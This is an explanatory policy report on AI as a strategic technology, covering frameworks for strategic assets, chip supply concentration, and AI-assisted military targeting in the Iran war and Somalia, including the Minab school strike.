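# AI as weapon, means of persuasion and economic lever: how its strategic uses shape national policy

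## What makes AI a strategic technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a page or writing a program. Many governments now treat it as a strategic technology, meaning one so important to the nation that the state manages it instead of leaving it to the market. They have three main reasons. Armed forces can fight with AI, states and others can use it to influence what people believe, and it can make a country richer or give that country power over others that depend on its chips and software.

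The word "AI" covers a chip, the model that runs on it and the product an office worker opens in a browser. Governments have much better reason to worry about some of these than others. Identifying which ones takes some technical background and a definition of "strategic" narrow enough to exclude some things.

### Building and running a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. In deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, developers feed the model large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model trained on pictures, whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine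 these into faces or objects. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Much of that money goes on compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. This work is largely multiplying big grids of numbers, which AI chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) do fast because they have thousands of small cores working in parallel. These chips are the most expensive item in AI data centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a shortage of switches, optical modules or cooling can delay usable capacity even after the GPUs have arrived.

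Running a trained model also takes compute, and more than it used to. Since January 2025, a growing share of the improvement in AI has come from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, in "reasoning" systems that generate intermediate steps before they answer. A state that obtains a model's weights therefore still needs chips to make full use of them.

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) gave the example of image recognition. The task is the same whether the software tags holiday photographs or, as in the US military's Project Maven, searches video from drones. Similarly, a system that writes working software can also help someone write malware. A state that tries to restrict AI's military uses will usually restrict civilian uses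 as well.

Many economists also call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and changes many kinds of work, as electricity did. ("General-purpose AI" means something narrower, a single system that can perform many tasks.) Such technologies tend to bring benefits slowly because they need other inventions and new ways of working. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of the dynamo, which needed the steam turbine, invented about a decade later, before electric power could spread across manufacturing. Ding has since argued that the spread of such a technology, or diffusion, matters more for national power than its invention.

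### Three kinds of superiority

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan from Harvard's Belfer Center, is an early and systematic source for the division of AI's effects into military, informational and economic ones. IARPA, the research agency of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requested the study, according to a notice from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Allen, 2017).

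Allen and Chan expected AI to create new military capabilities and make existing ones cheaper. A commercial drone for long-range parcel delivery could give a weak state or an armed group something close to a precision-strike weapon. Long hacking campaigns, which used to need a large skilled staff, might become mostly automated and be sold on the black market. They also expected AI to help intelligence services collect and analyse data, and to help anyone fabricate it. The economic effect could be a new industrial revolution, in which population size would matter less and a small country with an edge in AI could become far more powerful than its size suggests.

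"Superiority" is an awkward heading for some of this because it means a lead over others, and cheap drones and automated hacking would shrink the current leader's advantage. The study's own examples suggest that the United States has about as much to fear from the spread of AI as from falling behind in it.

Allen and Chan drew five policy lessons from four earlier cases: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. First, radical technology produces radical policy ideas, some of which governments will enact. Second, arms races are sometimes unavoidable, as when an 1899 treaty banning weaponised aircraft failed to prevent the air war of 1914–18, but governments can manage them. Third, government has to both promote and restrain commerce. Britain, for example, sold the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied it for a fighter. Fourth, safety improved in all four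 fields when governments set up formal organisations with the money and authority to pursue it. Fifth, a country's interests shift as the technology does. The United States went from aggressively developing biological weapons to giving them up once they became cheaper and simpler to make. Allen and Chan concluded that American policy should aim to preserve technological leadership, support peaceful use and manage catastrophic risk.

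Allen and Chan picked the four cases because those technologies had already proved transformative. A government can learn from the cases how to handle such a technology, but they are not evidence that AI is one. To argue that AI is transformative, the study relied on forecasts, including the economist Larry Summers's prediction that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century. It is too early to check that prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, but it found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

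Nearly any useful technology has some effect on armies, information and wealth, so a government cannot decide which parts of AI to manage just by sorting its effects under these headings.

### A test for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe designed a test for that purpose. Their starting point is that a thing can be vital without needing a government's attention. Infantry platoons cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can build or buy it easily, so no head of government has to plan for it. What calls for attention is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price therefore leaves out. Where there is one, firms left to themselves will do too little or too much from the nation's point of view. So will a navy or an air force that looks mainly to its own budget. Ding and Dafoe put this into a formula:

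*Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation*

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the size of the effects that firms and individual military organisations ignore. Nationalisation here means the degree to which those effects help or hurt one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

Because the terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. A new brewing technique might have a steep learning curve that keeps competitors out, but brewing has little effect on national power. The international fusion reactor ITER is important and hard for competitors to match, but any gains will spread across the 35 nations involved and beyond. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if a state already fully controls them. The formula measures how much further attention an asset needs from the top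 of government, and destructive power is only one input.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset acquires externalities of this kind. The first is cumulative advantage, where economies of scale, network effects or learning by doing make early leaders hard to catch. In 2021, Chinese aircraft engine makers still trailed the best manufacturers despite state support, because research was expensive and the learning curve was steep. Private investors tend to avoid such fields, which is the argument for public support.

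A technology can be strategic as infrastructure when its benefits spread so widely that whoever pays for it collects only a fraction of them. Railways benefited the American economy in this way in the nineteenth century. Radar is a military example. The German navy began work on it in the early 1930s and shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Britain's radar was less advanced at first, but the British built a working air defence system around it.

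Finally, dependence arises when an essential good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary could cut it off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives factories. A German firm that bought Chilean nitrate in peacetime had no reason to include this risk to the country in its costs.

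An asset can become strategic by more than one route, and the routes may conflict. Churchill considered converting the Royal Navy to oil, which would make the whole fleet faster and extend its range, but would also replace Britain's own coal with oil from distant countries.

Ding and Dafoe applied the test to the lists of "critical technologies" that American officials and industry groups drew up in the 1980s and 1990s, when Japan was the rival. The lists were too broad in some areas and missed critical goods in others. One official measure of the high-tech trade balance included scales and cash registers; when analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985–88 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. In 1986 Washington declared the entire machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports, which held back new suppliers in Belgium,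 Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Nobody had flagged rayon fibre, but when the clothing company Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, the Pentagon discovered that it was the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets.

In hindsight, these are good examples of errors the test would have caught, but they don't show that a country that avoided them would have ended up stronger. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge this, noting that Japan's later economic troubles, not better American lists, removed the machine-tool problem.

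### A chip, a frontier model and an office chatbot

Ding and Dafoe found all three routes in computer chips. They wrote before ChatGPT was released and did not score chatbots or frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), but their test extends to both fairly easily.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chip | High | High, by all three routes | High | High |
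| Frontier model | High | High, mainly cumulative and infrastructure | Mixed | High, but harder to hold on to |
| Ordinary office chatbot | Modest | Low | Low | Low |

AI chips are strategic mainly because buyers depend on a few companies, with almost no alternative suppliers at several stages of production. NVIDIA, an American company, controls the architecture and software of a typical accelerator, the processor that does the heavy arithmetic. TSMC in Taiwan may make the main piece of silicon. The memory comes from SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea or from Micron in the United States. A process called CoWoS joins the parts, and contractors such as Hon Hai assemble the finished system.

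*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the study uses a threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so that step scores 10,000. TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which scores 8,100. A single firm sells 86 percent of accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that TSMC also makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips depend on a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run.

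The other two routes also apply to chips. Few companies can afford the research and factories that each new generation requires. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots, although economists have disputed how much of this benefit goes beyond the firms that pay for it; one study that Ding and Dafoe cite found that chip makers captured most of the returns from their research. On nationalisation, the main stages of production are concentrated in a handful of places, and the governments there can refuse to license exports of processors, equipment or design tools. Export controls on chips depend on this concentration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that companies have a similar power, since they can ration scarce capacity or decline to serve a country. The nationalisation score could fall with time, because China is developing its own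 supply chain.

Most governments are at the receiving end of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks organisations by who supplies whom, and places chip and infrastructure companies such as TSMC and Broadcom near the top, with US federal agencies and the US military well below them. The exact order means little because the ranking draws on public sources that its compilers call incomplete, but a state that buys its AI from others depends on its suppliers, as the German nitrate buyer did.

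A frontier model scores as high as the chip on importance and nearly as high on externality. The cost of building one keeps most would-be competitors out, and its benefits can spread through the whole economy. Dependence is weaker, because there are substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a dozen language systems, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland. In the figures of *Artificial Intelligence* the concentration index for models is only about 500 when one counts by firm, equivalent to twenty firms of equal size. Counted by country it passes 5,000, which is what two equal countries would produce. A customer whose supplier cuts it off can therefore go to another company, but it may find that the alternatives are all in the same country or in that country's main rival. (The twenty-firm picture probably flatters the very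 top of the market, where fewer companies can pay the entry price.)

The frontier model loses points on nationalisation because an advantage in models can leak abroad in a way that an advantage in lithography machines does not. Researchers publish methods, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released.

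An office chatbot that summarises documents and drafts emails may be very useful to the firm that pays for it, but it scores low as a strategic technology because the government doesn't need to intervene. The firm gets most of the benefit, so it already has every incentive to buy the chatbot, and it can switch to another if the supplier fails.

That answer holds for one chatbot in one office. All such tools across an economy could still be strategic by the infrastructure route, because slow adoption everywhere could considerably reduce a country's growth. Ding and Dafoe concede that choosing the level at which to apply the test is an unsolved problem. They also sketch a fourth route, the "poisoned chalice", in which an adversary tampers with a component or with training data somewhere up the supply chain. A cheap chatbot from an unfriendly country could be strategic for that reason alone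 if it were installed on a defence ministry's computers.

They concluded that, for AI as a whole, infrastructure matters most and policy debate focuses too much on dependence. The concentration figures for chips have since made that focus easier to justify, but they do not refute the conclusion, because a state can secure its supply of chips and still fail to do much with them.

### An enabler, and who can use it

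Horowitz called AI an enabler that has more in common with the combustion engine or electricity than with a missile, submarine or tank. Armed forces can use it to steer a drone, interpret images or help a commander coordinate an operation, but in each case the force comes from something else.

If Horowitz is right, counting the countries that have AI is a poor way to measure military power, because so much depends on how their organisations use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and used it to carry spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Horowitz argues from such cases that the leading military power is at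 particular risk, because it has the most to lose from reorganising and may not notice that it needs to.

In his account, how long an inventor keeps its lead depends on where the military uses of AI come from. If they grow out of commercial products, companies around the world will copy them quickly, advanced armies will end up with systems of similar quality, and the advantage will go to whoever fields more of them or organises better around them. Copying will be slower, and the first mover will gain more, if the most important uses have no civilian counterpart. An example is software that manages a battle at machine speed and has to survive jamming and hacking. AI will also strengthen countries that are already strong if only the richest can afford the compute.

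Horowitz considered only narrow AI, systems that do one task, and he assumed that running a trained algorithm would take far less computing power than training it. Today's systems handle many tasks, so his comparison with electricity fits them even better. But they cost hundreds of millions to develop and need heavy computation whenever they are used, which brings them closer to the case in which the rich get richer. Open-weight models counter this trend for anyone who can afford the hardware.

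In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) look beyond armies to the power of states. They argue that large innovations change what power consists of, and they object to describing AI as a race won by the country that adopts the most of it soonest. In their account, such innovations add new sources of power, change the importance of old ones, and alter what states want. Railways made steel a source of power, and the combustion engine did the same for oil. Modern navies reduced the protection that an ocean gives. Industry let states grow rich through productivity, which made conquering territory a less attractive way to gain wealth.

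Daniels and Chang list data, skilled people, compute, and organisations that have adapted to use AI among the new sources of power it adds. They cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. *Artificial Intelligence* uses a longer-run estimate of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Daniels and Chang agree with Horowitz about organisations, and recall that the US Air Force preferred its crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it to change.

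The claim that AI could change states' goals is the most speculative part of their argument. More than 1.5 percent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police or informed for it. If software can do much of that work, authoritarian rule becomes cheaper, and more governments may be tempted by it. Cheap propaganda at scale might likewise lead a state to try to sway public opinion in another country where it would once have used force.

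Daniels and Chang expect population to count for less as a source of national power, because machines will replace workers and in time soldiers. They expect scientists and engineers to count for more, because AI will help each of them discover more. These predictions are in tension, since the first assumes that AI replaces people and the second that it assists them. Both can hold for a while if AI takes over routine work first. But if AI comes to do research as well as help with it, having many scientists would become less valuable for the same reason as having many conscripts, and the advantage would pass to the countries with the most compute.

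## AI in targeting and weapons

The best-documented military use of AI is choosing what to attack. AI is an enabler here, in Horowitz's sense, and many of the missiles and aircraft it directs are much older than the software. The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, runs from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the damage. AI can now do some of the work at nearly every step.

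The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began by searching drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Google, the Pentagon's first partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests and Palantir took its place. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the armed services to make it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Israel has used similar systems, called Gospel and Lavender, for years.

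### From sensor data to damage assessment

The targeting cycle starts with sensor data. In the war against Iran, Maven drew on radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An image shows only what was there on the day it was taken, and later steps can't recover what the sensors missed.

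Automatic detection comes next, with computer-vision models marking vehicles, buildings or people in more video than any staff could watch. The first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, cites these figures from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a model can still do badly in a landscape unlike the one it was trained on.

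Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers, and the detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It will flag 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its alerts will be wrong. Operators can raise the threshold for an alert, but then they will miss more launchers.

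Software can detect a vehicle correctly without identifying the people inside, so an accurate detection can also lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

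Fusion, the third step, combines the sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Two weak signals that agree, such as a radar return and an intercepted call, can be much better evidence than either alone, but only if they are independent. If a database entry and a map label both come from the same old report, the software may count an error in that report as two confirmations. The software also can't use records in systems that aren't connected to it.

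The software uses the combined picture to propose and rank targets. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, provided "an additional reasoning layer" inside Maven during the Iran war, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once someone accepts it.

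Maven then matches targets to weapons. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates possible plans, including the direction of attack and the munition. Planners can do this by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A plan aimed at the correct target can still be wrong about its surroundings, for example if nobody has recorded that the building next door is a clinic.

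After that, a person decides whether to strike. This decision is the main safeguard in the cycle, and it works only if the person has time, information and some reason to doubt the recommendation. People tend to check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

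The strike itself takes time that software can't remove. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour to reach a building 1,000 kilometres away, and people may walk in during that time.

Finally, analysts assess the damage, and software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike. The images may show a hole in a roof, but not whether the equipment inside still works or who was there. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, considers this the most important step to get right. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. If nobody checks the results, the armed forces cannot tell whether the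 tools are making things better or worse.

Small error rates add up over several steps. If five steps each go right 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five go right only about 90 percent of the time. A human reviewer can raise that figure by catching mistakes, but not when working from the same faulty record as the software.

### Drones that lose their radio link

Maven spreads the targeting cycle across a large organisation. A single small drone can perform several of the steps, and the war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to build such drones.

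A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, which arrives by radio. Many larger drones also rely on satellite positioning. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam both kinds of signal. The radio link is often worst in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and so low that hills or buildings block the signal. Autonomy in these drones is mostly a way to work around lost signals.

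One use of AI in drones is navigation without satellite signals. Software compares the camera's view of the ground with stored maps or satellite images, and estimates the drone's movement from how the picture changes between frames. Snow, darkness and featureless fields make this harder, as does shelling that has changed the landscape since it was mapped.

The other part is final guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it. At 100 kilometres an hour a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the software has to hold its lock only briefly. Smoke can break the lock, or the lock can jump to a similar object nearby. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian comes into view.

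In both cases a person still chooses the target. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target also takes over detection, nomination and approval, using only a small processor and a single camera. This difference matters legally. Countries at a United Nations conference in November 2026 were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so Maven would fall outside it, as Bot Mutiny notes. A drone that only follows its pilot's choice would presumably fall outside it too.

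Both armies also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. The fibre limits range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control to the end. Tracking software adds almost no weight by comparison and can run on a cheap chip. A drone equipped with it is close to the cheap precision weapon that Allen and Chan expected.

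### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, published a strategy for military AI on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran. Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wanted commanders to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed from the start, instead of adding it to old procedures. Seven projects were to lead this change, each with one person in charge and a first demonstration within six months.

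| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technologists test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Faster simulation, to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
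| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" on adversaries |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Develop a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

Hegseth reasoned that an armed force that learns and updates faster will beat one that waits for perfect tools. He therefore wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which has led to disputes with suppliers.

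Officers in the field give more concrete reasons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If a missile launcher fires and drives away within 20 minutes, an air force that needs an hour to find and approve a target will be too late to hit it. Speed can also protect a force's own people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A Palantir spokesperson has also claimed that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

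Conley's warnings are probably the best case for speed, because a false alarm usually only sends a pilot on a detour. Hegseth's argument applies the same rule to targeting, where a false alarm can kill people. Its weak point is what the department measures. He asked for monthly figures on how quickly the projects deploy AI and complete their cycles, and for further measures of use and "mission impact". He didn't ask for a measure of wrong targets or civilian harm, and he listed testing and certification among the policies that can block rapid fielding. A programme manager reporting cycle times every month would have an obvious reason to shorten the checks.

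### The Iran war and the time for review

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, and had killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, while Pentagon officials give the same number for the first 38 days. The officials' count works out to an average of about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate.

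One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. To give every target a full hour, the military would have needed 42 teams working around the clock. At the average pace over the 38 days, ten teams would have had about 42 minutes per target.

These are limits on the time available for a new review on the day, and they don't show how long anyone spent. Planners can examine fixed targets such as bases and bunkers for weeks or years before a war, and probably did so for many of the first thousand. They have much less time to examine targets that appear during the fighting, or to make a final check that an old target still matches its file. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly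 small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes would follow.

Even with good reviewers, a campaign that strikes more targets at the same error rate makes more mistakes. If planners were wrong about 1 percent of 13,000 targets, they made 130 mistakes. A military that uses AI to multiply its strikes therefore has to lower its error rate to keep the number of mistakes constant.

Nobody has published a figure for how many targets the same force would have struck without AI. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and the United States and Israel had prepared for this attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven helped strike the 13,000 targets, which is a weaker claim than saying it made that number possible.

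### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

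The physical evidence points clearly to the United States. Munitions experts matched the fragments to a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use that missile, according to Just Security, a legal journal. A preliminary military inquiry also found that American forces were likely responsible. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The origin of the mistake is fairly clear too. The Defense Intelligence Agency's file still classed the school as a military site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. It had its own website and posted on social media, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that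 wasn't connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American coverage of the inquiry.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Maven was in use for the opening attack, and officials have said so openly. The further claims come from anonymous officials or from news reports about the unpublished inquiry:

- Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to a Bloomberg report that EconoTimes cites.
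- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's reply was that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it.
- The platform for developing targets did contain warnings that the intelligence was old, and senior officers ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
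- Humans working from old data were to blame, not AI, according to Semafor's sources.

The second and third claims are hard to reconcile. If the staff were waiting for a warning that never came, the software or their beliefs about it were partly at fault, but if officers overrode warnings, the software worked. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one the staff were watching. A record of what the operators saw on their screens would probably settle the matter, but none is public.

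The claim that Maven recommended the site is also limited evidence that AI was at fault. The intelligence file already listed the place as a military target, so any program that sorted the file, with or without AI, might have recommended it. Erfan (2026), writing in an openly partisan newsletter, blames AI in the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the Bloomberg findings relayed in the article also include flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts.

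Haste on the first day can't be the whole explanation either, since the record had been wrong for a decade and an analyst had noticed the change seven years before the strike. But speed may have removed the last chance to catch the error. Experts told Semafor that comparing old and new satellite pictures could have revealed the change, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Software is well suited to this task, so Minab can serve as an argument for more AI in targeting, provided that someone uses it to look for reasons not to strike. Lewis says that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

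Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would be little reassurance, because a person who approves a strike based on an incorrect file is checking the recommendation against the same incorrect information that produced it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can show how an error happens, but not how often errors occur. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, tried to address their frequency with figures from Somalia, where it has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny gives the results.

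| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The change in the last row of the table is from roughly 9 strikes to a little over 30, few enough that the change could easily be due to chance.

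The study can't show that Maven caused the increases in strikes and deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the study compares two periods rather than strikes with and without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have contributed to both increases. The Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, says that other factors contributed.

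The figures are weak evidence against the claim that Maven protected civilians. The early models should have worked relatively well in Somalia, because their first training material was thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. If better detection had sharply reduced mistakes, deaths per strike might have fallen even under looser rules, but they rose. They might have risen further without Maven, though nobody outside the Pentagon can test that until it releases a list of the strikes that used AI.

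Maven is meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. If it succeeds, civilian deaths can rise even if each strike is as accurate as before. The Pentagon's case leaves out this possibility, which applies to both Somalia and Iran.

### Whether faster targeting wins wars

The argument for speed depends on three assumptions: that AI shortens the targeting cycle, that a shorter cycle destroys more of the enemy's forces, and that this destruction brings the enemy to terms. American officers' accounts support the first assumption, and the strike totals make the second plausible. The war with Iran gives little support to the third.

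Cooper argues that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Nine months after the first strikes, however, O'Connor found no conclusive outcome. Khamenei's son now leads the country. Iran still attacks American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that enter the Strait of Hormuz, which is effectively under blockade. Cooper may be right that Iran is weaker, since degrading its abilities means only reducing them. If so, the United States met its objective, but that was not enough to end the war.

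By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A faster way of finding targets is of little use to a force that has few left worth hitting. American commanders had met the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan without AI. The United States had overwhelming firepower in those long wars, as it did in Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War, which it won quickly. Firepower therefore doesn't explain why some wars were quick victories and others were long, and a system that delivers more of it per day probably wouldn't change the pattern.

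Feldstein argues that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts Iran among a longer series of failures of strategic air power, with or without AI. On both readings, the tools largely worked as designed, but planners expected too much of bombing.

One war is weak evidence for a general rule. Nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone without Maven, and more Americans might have died. Hegseth's argument also concerns a race against rivals that can field similar systems. A military with slow targeting could lose a war against such a rival, even if fast targeting alone would not be enough to win it. Iran, which was never in that race, has kept fighting by other means, including drones and pressure on shipping. The Washington Institute's *Technology, War, and the Limits of Innovation Power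 in the Middle East* finds that Israel and Iran have both used drones and other technology inventively on the battlefield, with uncertain strategic results.

Stanley has come close to conceding the point from inside the Pentagon. He told the September conference that his department was "really good" at the tactical uses of AI. But he said it did not understand its own supply chain well enough, from the purchase of parts to the delivery of munitions, and had underestimated how long wars would last. He now wants to use AI to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days, the last of which the war with Iran passed in August.

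## AI in cyberattack and defence

An attack on a computer can start from anywhere with an internet connection. Many attacks begin with a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended, such as read files or run a program. Hackers use these flaws for crime and espionage (Carrier Management, 2026), and armed forces can also use them for sabotage. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

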